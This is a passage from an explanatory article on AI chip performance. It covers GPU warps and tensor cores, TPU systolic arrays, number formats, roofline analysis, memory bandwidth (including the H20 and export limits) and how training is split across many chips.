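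Batching works less well for attention. Users share the model's weights, but each conversation has its own keys and values. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts operations on these keys and values separately because they involve no weights, and the work per token depends on the total length of the sequence. A server handling many long conversations therefore has a lot of arithmetic and data that it cannot share between them.

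Batching also raises throughput without reducing latency. A user whose request is in a batch of 2,048 gets a reply no sooner than one whose request is processed alone, and possibly a little later. This is acceptable in a data centre with thousands of customers. But a chip on a drone processes data only from that drone's sensors, so it has no requests from other users to fill a batch.

Generating tokens one after another is a greater constraint now that many models write out long reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens per second, a reply of 300 tokens takes three seconds, but 30,000 tokens of reasoning take five minutes. A company can buy more chips to serve more users at once, but each user still waits the five minutes. By Amdahl's law, the serial part of a task limits how much parallel computing can speed it up, and longer reasoning makes that part longer.

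Developers can partly work around this limit. Several chips can divide the work on each token, although they then spend time exchanging results. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the ones that pass. Like branch prediction in a CPU, this wastes work when the guesses are wrong. A developer can also run many attempts at the same problem in parallel and pick the best. This uses parallel hardware well, but it does not help if the problem needs a single long argument in which each step builds on the one before.

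### How much parallelism ordinary software leaves unused

A calculation that could run in parallel still runs slowly if the software does not spread it over the hardware. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues measured this effect in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) by multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an 18-core server. This experiment produced the 62,000-fold speed-up mentioned in the previous section. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, twice as many as the layer worked out above.

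They started with four lines of Python and improved the program in stages, each of which kept the earlier improvements:

| Version | Time in seconds | Gain over the previous version | Share of the server's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 (about 7 hours) | – | less than 0.01% |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 times | 0.01% |
| C | 543 | 4.4 times | 0.03% |
| Work divided among the cores | 69.8 | 7.8 times | 0.24% |
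| Matrices divided into blocks | 3.8 | 18.4 times | 4.3% |
| Vector instructions added | 1.1 | 3.5 times | 15% |
| Specific vector instructions chosen by the programmer | 0.41 | 2.7 times | 40% |

Switching from Python to C gives the first speedup, a factor of 47, without relying on parallel hardware. Leiserson explains in his lecture that a program called an interpreter reads and performs each Python statement in turn, whereas C is compiled before it runs.

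The C program was still more than 1,300 times slower than the final version. It used one of the server's 18 cores and reached only 0.03 percent of the server's peak speed. Using all the cores and the vector instructions made it about 70 times faster. The remaining factor of 18 came from dividing the matrices into blocks that fit in the caches. Blocks reduce the number of memory accesses, as Leiserson's lecture shows. Computing one full row of the result, which has 4,096 numbers, takes 16.8 million accesses. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes only about 528,000 because the program uses each number it loads 64 times.

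The speedup from each stage depends partly on the order of the stages. Dividing the work among 18 cores made the program only 7.8 times faster, probably because the cores were often waiting for memory. In a separate run for the lecture, Leiserson first rearranged the loops to suit the caches and turned on the compiler's optimisations. Dividing the work then made the program 18 times faster, the most that could be expected from 18 cores.

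That run also shows how easily a programmer can get parallel code wrong. The multiplication has three nested loops. Dividing the outermost loop among the cores cut the time from 55 seconds to about 3. Dividing the innermost loop instead raised it to 532 seconds, almost ten times the original, because the pieces of work were so small that handing them out took longer than doing them.

In an article for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson and two of his co-authors wrote that most existing software is based on decades-old models in which a processor performs one operation at a time. The experiment supports their view that much hardware goes unused, but it does not show that other software could gain as much. Matrix multiplication is close to an ideal case, and Leiserson warned in his lecture that not all code is so easy to run in parallel. AI developers also usually write in Python, but they rarely write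 slow loops like those in the first version. Instead, they call libraries in which specialists have already tuned the multiplication.

Leiserson and colleagues also ran the multiplication on a graphics card, the AMD FirePro S9150, where it took 70 milliseconds. That is nearly six times as fast as the best CPU version, almost 8,000 times as fast as the plain C program, and about 360,000 times as fast as the Python program. The measured speedup of a GPU over a CPU therefore depends heavily on how well the CPU's software uses the CPU's own parallel hardware.

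## How GPUs and tensor processors perform that arithmetic

In a GPU, every few dozen arithmetic units share one simple set of control circuits. This suits programs in which many units do the same thing at once, but some other kinds run badly.

### Threads, warps and multiprocessors

The main building block of an Nvidia GPU is the streaming multiprocessor (SM), which corresponds roughly to a CPU core. The H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has 132 of them. Stanford CS149's lecture *Hardware Specialization* (2025) shows that each SM has four partitions. Each partition has its own scheduler and registers, and 32 units that can each do one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, so the chip has 16,896 of these units.

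A programmer writes the instructions for a single thread and specifies how many threads to run. In a GPU version of the bank's fee program, each thread handles one account, so a million accounts require a million threads. The program no longer needs a loop to go through the accounts.

The hardware groups the threads into warps of 32, which normally execute the same instruction at the same time on different data. *AZP* (2020), a paper on graphics in games, explains that the SM fetches, decodes and schedules each instruction once for the whole warp. The SM then reads the inputs, does the arithmetic and writes the result separately for each thread. A warp therefore works much like a CPU's vector instruction, but with 32 numbers instead of 16 and separate registers for each thread.

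In the simplest GPU program for matrix multiplication, each thread computes one entry of the result. The layer from the previous section, with 2,048 tokens and 4,096 neurons, has 8.4 million outputs, so it needs 262,144 warps. The programmer divides the threads into blocks that can run independently. According to Nvidia's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, this lets a GPU with more SMs run more blocks at once without changes to the program.

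### Switching between warps to hide waits

An H100 SM can hold 64 warps, or 2,048 threads, although it has enough 32-bit units for only four warps per cycle. In every cycle, each of its four schedulers picks a warp whose next instruction has its inputs ready. When one warp has to wait for memory, the scheduler runs another, which helps keep the units busy.

Suppose a load from memory takes 480 cycles and each warp executes 32 instructions between loads, one per cycle. A scheduler with only one warp would be busy for 32 of every 512 cycles, or 6 percent of the time. If the scheduler has 16 warps, its share of the 64, then while one waits the other 15 supply 15 × 32 = 480 instructions, and the scheduler is never idle. Each load still takes 480 cycles, so the GPU gains throughput without reducing latency.

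AMD's server cores use the same method with two threads each. A GPU can use it on a much larger scale because it keeps the registers of all its warps on the chip, so switching takes no extra time. These registers take a lot of memory, 256 kilobytes in each SM of an H100. That is enough to give each of 2,048 threads 32 registers of 32 bits. If a program needs 64 per thread, only half as many threads fit, and the schedulers have fewer warps to choose from.

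### When threads take different branches

The threads in a warp share one stream of instructions, so the warp slows down when a branch sends them in different directions. Engineers call this thread divergence. In the fee program, the threads with overdrawn accounts have to subtract the fee and the others skip that step. The SM runs the subtraction with only the first group active while the rest of the warp waits. If both sides of a branch contain work, the SM runs one side and then the other.

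If each account has a one-in-fifty chance of being overdrawn, a CPU seldom mispredicts the branch. On a GPU, the chance that all 32 accounts in a warp are in credit is 0.98³², or about 52 percent. In the other 48 percent of warps, the SM has to run the subtraction, usually for a single account. This hardly matters when the step takes two instructions, but it would if each overdrawn account needed a thousand.

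*Characterizing Warp Divergence from Pascal to Blackwell* (Dale, 2026) measured the slowdown from divergence on five generations and variants of Nvidia GPU. The test program split a warp into 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 groups, each taking a different path with the same amount of work. Running time rose in proportion to the number of paths. With 32 paths, the program took 31.7 to 31.9 times as long as with one, so the GPU lost essentially all the benefit of running 32 threads together.

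Filling the GPU with more warps did not reduce the penalty for a 32-way split, which stayed at roughly 30 times whether the chip was lightly loaded or full. While one warp waits for memory, others can use the time, but a divergent warp occupies the scheduler with extra instructions, so no other warp can use that time. Since 2017, Nvidia's GPUs have tracked each thread's position in the program separately, which prevents some programs from getting stuck. Dale found the same penalty on a GPU from before that change.

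Programmers have two main remedies. For a short branch, they or the compiler can have every thread calculate both results and keep the right one. In Dale's tests, this removed the penalty for a two-way split. They can also sort the data so that threads in the same warp take the same path, for example by grouping a bank's overdrawn accounts together, since different warps can take different paths without a penalty. Neither remedy helps much with software such as a compiler or an operating system, in which nearly every step depends on a different test. Matrix multiplication doesn't have this problem because none of its branches depend on the data.

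### The energy cost of an instruction

Sharing control among 32 threads saves energy as well as space. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), said in the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* that an out-of-order ARM processor core uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, while adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 0.032 picojoules. When the core performs such an addition, more than 99.9 percent of the energy therefore goes on something other than the addition itself.

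A GPU instruction is simpler but still has a large overhead. Dally puts the cost of fetching it, decoding it and fetching its inputs at 30 picojoules. One multiply-accumulate on 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth of that. Engineers can reduce the overhead somewhat, but they gain more by having each instruction do more arithmetic:

| Instruction | Arithmetic energy | Overhead | Overhead relative to arithmetic |
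|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 2,000% |
| Four products added together | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 500% |
| Multiplication of two 4-by-4 matrices | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 27% |

(Dally's slide lists 22 percent in the last row, apparently because it counts the overhead there as a share of the total. The Stanford lecture lists 27 percent.) The matrix instruction does 64 multiply-accumulates using 140 picojoules. With separate instructions, the same work would take 64 × 31.5, or 2,016 picojoules, 14 times as much. The figures are for an older manufacturing process with larger transistors, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values.

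### Tensor cores

A tensor core is a unit inside an SM that carries out such a matrix instruction. Nvidia introduced it in 2017 with a GPU called the V100. According to Nvidia's *Volta Tuning Guide*, each tensor core computes

D = A × B + C

where all four are 4-by-4 matrices. The result has 16 entries, each of which is the sum of four products plus the matching entry of C. That makes 16 × 4 = 64 multiply-accumulates, and the first tensor cores did all of them in one clock cycle. An ordinary arithmetic unit does one.

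To multiply larger matrices, the software cuts them into small blocks. The layer with 2,048 tokens and 4,096 neurons requires 512 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 537 million, multiplications of 4-by-4 blocks. This works because the tensor core can take the total of the earlier products as its input C and add each new product to it. Nvidia lists the V100's peak speed as 125 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores and 15.7 trillion on its ordinary 32-bit units. At those rates, the layer takes about 0.55 milliseconds on the tensor cores and 4.4 on the ordinary units.

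Later tensor cores handle larger blocks. In the H100, they perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 134 trillion for the ordinary units, according to the Stanford lecture. The amount of work per instruction has grown even faster. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, tested the B200, a 2024 GPU, with blocks of up to 256 by 16 and 16 by 256. One instruction at the largest size triggers 256 × 256 × 16, or slightly over a million, multiply-accumulates. A single thread can start a large matrix instruction on the B200, whereas the H100's generation required four warps to synchronise first.

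Tensor cores only multiply and add matrices. The GPU's ordinary units compute the softmax in attention, replace negative numbers with zero and run any other code.

### The systolic array of a TPU

Google's TPU has one large matrix unit instead of hundreds of small ones. The unit is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours in every clock cycle. The term "systolic" comes from the pumping of the heart, which the regular movement of data resembles.

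A grid of two by two cells can run the small layer from the previous section. Neuron A had the weights 4 and −1, neuron B had 2 and −3, and the two tokens were (1, 2) and (3, 1). Each column holds one neuron's weights, one per cell, and the weights stay in place. The tokens' numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right per cycle, while the partial sums move down. Each token's second number enters the bottom row one cycle after its first number enters the top row, so that it meets that token's partial sum.

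| Cycle | Top left (weight 4) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight −1) | Bottom right (weight −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 + 2 × (−1) = **2** | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 2 = 6 | 12 + 1 × (−1) = **11** | 2 + 2 × (−3) = **−4** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 6 + 1 × (−3) = **3** |

The numbers in bold leave the bottom of the grid as finished results and match those worked out by hand. In cycle 2, for example, the bottom left cell receives the 4 from above and the first token's second number, 2, from the left. With more tokens, the third would enter at the top left in cycle 3, and all four cells would be busy from then on.

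The array saves energy because it reads each number from memory only once. Each token's number is used by two cells in this example, and by 256 in the first TPU, which has a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Those 65,536 cells each do two operations per cycle at 700 megahertz, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second.

The TPU also needs very few instructions. One 12-byte instruction can multiply a batch of 200 inputs by a full grid of weights, which takes 13 million multiply-accumulates. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that control circuits occupy 2 percent of the chip. The TPU has no caches, branch prediction or out-of-order execution.

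A large grid wastes work when the matrices do not fit it. One of Google's networks used matrices of 600 by 600 weights. Covering one of these takes nine grids of 256 by 256, with useful weights in only 61 percent of the cells. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a grid of 512 by 512 would have taken 32 microseconds for this matrix instead of 18, because even more of the grid would have been empty. The Stanford lecture describes tensor cores as systolic arrays too, so GPUs and tensor processors differ mainly in the size of the grid and the amount of general-purpose hardware around it.

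### Number formats

The first TPU used eight-bit whole numbers. Most AI chips now use short floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent, and the rest give a fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

The number π, for instance, is about 1.5708 × 2¹. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine how exact it is.

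| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 3.141592653589793 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

BF16 is a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but less precision. A second version of FP8 has five exponent bits and two fraction bits, and its largest finite value is 57,344.

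Shorter numbers take less memory and less energy to move, in proportion to their length, but the work of multiplying them falls much faster. In long multiplication on paper, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two numbers of *n* digits take *n* × *n* small products. A hardware multiplier does roughly the same with bits. FP32 has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, and FP16 has 11, so an FP32 multiplication takes about 4.8 times as many small products (24² versus 11²).

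Dally lists circuit areas that can test this rule, alongside energy figures that Mark Horowitz published in 2014:

| Operation | Energy | Circuit area |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, FP32 | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² |
| Multiply, FP16 | 1.1 pJ | 1,640 µm² |
| Multiply, 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 pJ | 3,495 µm² |
| Multiply, 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 pJ | 282 µm² |
| Add, 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 pJ | 137 µm² |
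| Add, 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 pJ | 36 µm² |

The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the FP16 one, almost exactly as predicted. For whole numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 should shrink the multiplier by a factor of 16, and the actual factor is 12. The adder shrinks only by a factor of about four, in proportion to the number of bits.

Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles a chip's speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, even though the multiplier shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Wires and registers shrink only in proportion to length, and the circuits that add up the products often do not shrink, because they must handle longer numbers than the multipliers do. Above 2,048, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and a running total of ones would stop there. To avoid this, tensor cores can multiply in FP16 and keep the total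 in FP32.

Neural networks tolerate this loss of exactness well, since each output is a sum of thousands of products and many of the rounding errors cancel out. FP4 has only 15 different values, from −6 to 6. The B200 makes it usable by storing a shared scale factor for each block of 16 or 32 numbers, so that every block can use the full range. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured the effect of lower precision on the perplexity of two language models, meaning how uncertain each model is about the next token. Compared with FP16, FP8 raised perplexity by about 2 percent, and storing the weights in FP4 raised it by 8 to 9 percent. A company may accept that increase for a cheaper chatbot, but physics simulations often need FP64, and recent AI chips have few units for it.

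### Google's 2017 comparison

Jouppi and colleagues tested the first TPU on the six networks that dominated Google's inference work. Two consisted of plain layers like the one above, two were of a type then common for speech and translation, and two were for image-like data, including one from the Go program AlphaGo. None was a transformer. They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in the same data centres in 2015.

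The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU when the networks Google used most were given more weight, and 14.5 times as fast when all six were weighted equally. Its speed on individual networks ranged from 1.2 times the CPU's, for one of the speech and translation networks, to 71 times, for one of the image networks. Excluding the host server's power, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU.

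The GPU was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the CPU, partly because of a limit on response time. The developers required 99 percent of answers within 7 milliseconds for the most common type of network. The GPU needed large batches to reach full speed, but these took too long. It reached 37 percent of its maximum throughput within the limit, while the TPU reached 80 percent.

The TPU arguably had weak competition. The K80 used a GPU design from 2012, and the CPU ran most of the networks in floating-point arithmetic while the TPU used simpler eight-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues tried eight-bit arithmetic on the CPU for one network, which made it about 3.5 times as fast. If the other networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in work per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. They also acknowledged that Nvidia's newer P40 could do 47 trillion eight-bit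 operations per second, half the TPU's peak, but said it was not available in early 2015.

The advantage over the CPU is much smaller once this objection is taken into account, though a factor of at least 12 is still substantial. The study's comparison with GPUs is now mainly of historical interest, because Nvidia introduced tensor cores in the year the study appeared, adopting the same idea of one instruction that triggers many multiplications.

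### How fast GPUs have improved

Dally calculated that Nvidia's GPUs became about 1,000 times faster at inference in ten years, from 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to instructions that do more work, and 2 to sparsity, a method in which the chip skips half of the multiplications if at least two of every four weights are zero. By his account, better manufacturing, including smaller transistors, contributed a factor of only 2.5.

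The total is somewhat misleading because it compares 32-bit operations at the start with 8-bit ones at the end. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise such comparisons because they roughly double the apparent rate of progress, and because numbers cannot keep getting shorter. They instead measured each format separately across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, without counting sparsity. Peak FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 every 1.67 years, which over ten years means increases of about 127 times and 63 times. For the fastest GPU of each year alone, FP16 performance doubled every 1.32 years.

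Even these rates include some gains that Nvidia cannot repeat. GPUs before 2016 had no hardware for FP16, so the researchers used their FP32 speed instead, and they switched to tensor core figures as soon as those existed. Together, the two changes raised FP16 performance roughly tenfold within a few years. Prices rose, so FP16 performance per dollar doubled only about every two years. Memory bandwidth also grew more slowly than arithmetic speed.

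### A current CPU and a current AI chip

The newest GPU in that study is Nvidia's B300, from 2025. It draws 1,100 watts and peaks at 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare it with two top CPUs of the same year, Intel's Xeon 6978P and AMD's Threadripper PRO 9995WX. The B300 uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and costs almost five times as much.

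The AMD chip has 96 cores, each of which can start two vector instructions per cycle, each performing 16 multiply-accumulates. At the chip's base clock rate of 2.5 gigahertz, its estimated peak is about 15 trillion FP32 operations per second. The ordinary units of an H100 reach 67 trillion, only about four times as much, so most of an AI chip's lead comes from its matrix units and shorter numbers.

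A CPU with its own matrix units comes closer still. The Intel chip has 120 cores, and its AMX units can do 1,024 16-bit operations per core per cycle. At 2.1 gigahertz, that is roughly 260 trillion operations per second, though the cores may slow down under that load. The B300 should reach about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, half its FP8 rate. That is nearly nine times the Intel chip's peak, about four times as much per watt, and less than twice as much per dollar. The B300's rate at FP4, which AMX does not support, is about 27 times the CPU's eight-bit rate. CSET's estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster than CPUs dates from 2020, before Intel's server CPUs had matrix units.

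These are all peak rates, which assume that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Vendors also often quote the rate with sparsity, which is twice as high but applies only if the weights contain enough zeros. Measured speeds are generally lower. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that the older type of matrix instruction averaged only 62.9 percent of the theoretical peak on a GPU of the H100's generation. Software has to use the newer instructions to get closer to the peak. Tensor cores also ran more slowly on random numbers, probably because varied data makes more transistors switch, so the chip lowers its clock rate to stay within its power limit.

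Performance on real workloads can fall much further below the peak. On Google's six networks, the first TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second out of a possible 92 trillion. One image network reached 86 trillion, but one of the speech and translation networks reached only 2.8 trillion, or 3 percent of the peak. On average, the matrix unit was idle for 43 percent of its cycles while weights loaded from memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that raising the clock rate by 50 percent would have made almost no difference, but using the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

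## Memory and the links between chips

Google's first TPU spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and the arithmetic units in current AI chips often wait too. A processor has room for only a little memory on its own piece of silicon. The largest cache on an H100 holds 60 megabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The GPU therefore keeps the weights in separate memory chips and fetches them again each time it runs the model.

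Fetching data from memory also uses a lot of energy. Reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap is so large that a chip can only be efficient if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

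### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The arithmetic intensity of a calculation is the number of operations it performs for each byte that moves between the processor and its memory. A formula called the roofline model uses it to give an upper limit on speed:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the limit rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat, like a roof. The corner is the balance point, which equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits calculations to the left of that point, and arithmetic speed limits those to the right.

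Nvidia's H200 can read or write 4.8 trillion bytes of memory per second. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second for the chip, but that figure assumes sparsity. Lenovo Press also lists the rate without sparsity, 990 trillion. Dividing 990 by 4.8 gives the balance point, about 206 operations per byte. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates a similar figure, 214, for a version of the H100.

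The layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, applied to 2,048 tokens, requires 68.7 billion operations. In FP16, the weights take up 33.6 million bytes, and the inputs and outputs 16.8 million each. If the GPU moves each number once, the total is 67.1 million bytes and the intensity is 1,024 operations per byte, far above the balance point. The arithmetic takes at least 69 microseconds and the memory traffic only 14, so the tensor cores can stay busy while data arrives.

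For a single token, the layer requires 33.6 million operations, but the GPU must still read all 33.6 million bytes of weights. The intensity is therefore about 1 operation per byte, which limits the speed to 4.8 trillion operations per second, half a percent of the peak. Reading the weights takes 7 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.03. Processing 2,048 tokens takes only about ten times as long as processing one.

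Real programs run below the roofline. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) cites measurements in which GPUs with fast memory reached only about 27 percent of this calculated limit when generating text for one user, because starting each small piece of work caused a delay.

### Prompts, replies and long conversations

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a language model processes a prompt, the stage called prefill. Memory usually limits decoding, the stage in which the model writes its reply token by token. To generate each token of a reply to a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has to read 140 gigabytes of weights from memory. An H200 takes 29 milliseconds to read that much, so it can generate at most 34 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token would take only 0.14 milliseconds.

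Batching users' requests raises the intensity, and for the layer above, an H200 reaches its balance point with about 230 users. But the GPU also has to store the keys and values of every earlier token in each conversation. Patel and Singh give the size of this key-value cache for 16-bit numbers:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, which makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 42.9 gigabytes, so three such conversations take up almost as much memory as the model's weights.

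A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. After loading the weights, it has room for 23 such conversations, a tenth of the batch needed to keep its tensor cores busy. Even a larger batch would not raise the intensity of attention, because conversations do not share keys and values.

Developers have therefore changed the models to suit the memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses the keys and values in its DeepSeek-V3 model to about 70 kilobytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, compares this with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Storing weights in fewer bits also helps, since halving the bytes doubles the speed limit.

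Some chip designers avoid separate memory altogether. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists a processor from the company Groq whose on-chip memory delivers 80 trillion bytes per second, 17 times the H200's bandwidth. That memory holds only 230 megabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model would need more than 600 of these chips. The same paper reports that several suppliers, including Nvidia, began combining different hardware for prefill and decoding in 2026. Nvidia pairs its Rubin GPUs with Groq processors.

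### Why the H20 is weak for training but strong for inference

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export limits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, it was the best chip that could legally be sold to China until President Trump approved sales of the H200. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on serving large models, lists the H20 at 148 trillion FP16 operations per second, 15 percent of the H100's rate. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and more memory bandwidth (about 4 trillion bytes per second compared with 3.35 trillion). Its balance point is therefore 37 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

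The roofline formula gives these upper limits for the same layer, in trillions of operations per second:

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 53 | 76 |
| 64 | 62 | 148 | 208 | 298 |
| 256 | 228 | 148 | 762 | 990 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 148 | 990 | 990 |

The H20 has a higher speed limit than the H100 for batches of up to about 45 tokens. For small batches its advantage is 19 percent, which comes from its higher memory bandwidth (4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19). This is close to published figures. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) claims that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives 20 percent for small batches. For large batches, the H100 is up to 6.7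 times as fast as the H20.

Liu calculated how long 16 H20s would take to read a prompt and to generate tokens with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, using 8-bit numbers. Reading a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes about 606 trillion operations. At half their peak speed, the H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds for this, and 16 H100s would need 38 milliseconds. To generate one token for each of 64 users with conversations of that length, the H20s would spend 19.7 milliseconds reading memory and only 3 milliseconds on arithmetic, so faster tensor cores would hardly help. These are calculated limits, but in tests on such a cluster, memory reached 81 percent of its rated speed and arithmetic reached 89 percent.

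Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so a developer would need six or seven H20s to replace one H100, along with the power and links to run them. But the line between training and inference has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the training software adjusts the weights based on how good they were. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck. This supports the Institute for Progress' argument in *The H20 Problem* that inference has become central to training, and that a chip specialised for inference can therefore help build more capable models.

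An export limit based only on arithmetic speed would miss differences in memory bandwidth. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security included memory bandwidth in the limits that determine which chips qualify for its more lenient licence review.

### High-bandwidth memory

The H20 and other data-centre GPUs get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer stacks several memory chips, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, and places the stack beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows many more connections. A standard server memory module has 64 data lines, while each HBM stack in the H200 has 1,024. The H200's six stacks have 6,144 lines in total, and each line must carry about 6.25 billion bits per second for the chip to reach 4.8 trillion bytes per second.

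The H100 and H200 show how much memory matters, because they have the same processor chip and peak arithmetic speed but different memory. According to the Institute for Progress, the H100 has five stacks of memory, while the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The H200's memory bandwidth is 43 percent higher, so it can generate text up to 43 percent faster in small batches.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs first used HBM in 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the first version raised the highest bandwidth from 333 to 732 billion bytes per second, but held only half as much as the largest ordinary graphics memory. Across all the GPUs in their study, memory size doubled every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41 years. At that rate, bandwidth grows about 8-fold in ten years, compared with 127-fold for FP16 speed.

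Much of that gap arose when tensor cores were introduced, and it has not grown steadily since. Nvidia's B300 has a bandwidth of about 8 trillion bytes per second, which gives it a balance point of 281 at 16 bits, slightly below the H100's, but 1,750 at FP4. The newer Rubin, which Nvidia began producing in quantity in the second half of 2026, has a bandwidth of more than 20 trillion bytes per second but the same 288 gigabytes of memory as the B300.

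According to an International Energy Agency analysis cited by Patel and Singh, a shortage of HBM began in 2025 and should last until at least the end of 2027. A chip company with enough processors can therefore still lack the memory to make as many AI chips as it wants to sell.

### How thousands of chips train one model

Training needs even more memory than inference. For each weight, the software also keeps a gradient and two running averages that smooth the adjustments. With the number formats DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, this adds up to about 12 bytes per weight. The model has 671 billion weights, so the total is about 8 trillion bytes, enough to fill a hundred 80-gigabyte GPUs before they store any intermediate results. Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work among GPUs.

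**Splitting the data** gives each GPU a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. In the earlier gradient example, the first token contributed 0.5 and the second −0.3. If two GPUs process one token each, they exchange these numbers, both get the sum of 0.2, and both make the same adjustment. The GPUs repeat this for every weight after each step. A model with 70 billion weights has 140 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, and with a common method of adding them up, each GPU sends almost twice that. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, this takes about 5.6 seconds. A larger batch gives the GPUs more arithmetic to do for each exchange without adding to this traffic.

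**Splitting the matrices**, or tensor parallelism, gives each GPU some of the neurons in a layer. If one GPU computes neuron A and another computes neuron B, every neuron in the next layer still depends on both results, so the GPUs must exchange data in every layer. The outputs of the layer with 2,048 tokens take up 16.8 million bytes. Sending them at 50 gigabytes per second takes 336 microseconds, nearly five times as long as one H200 takes to compute the whole layer. NVLink, Nvidia's link between nearby GPUs, carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on an H200 and cuts the time to 37 microseconds. Engineers therefore generally split matrices only among GPUs with links this fast.

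**Splitting the layers**, or pipeline parallelism, puts the first few layers on one GPU, the next few on another, and so on. Each GPU only passes its outputs to the next, so there is little traffic. The later GPUs are idle at first, though, and the earlier ones at the end. To reduce this, the software divides the batch into small parts and sends them through one after another. With *s* stages and *m* parts that take equal time, each GPU is busy for this share of the time:

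*m* / (*m* + *s* − 1)

With 16 stages, a single part keeps each GPU busy only 6 percent of the time, while 64 parts raise this to 81 percent.

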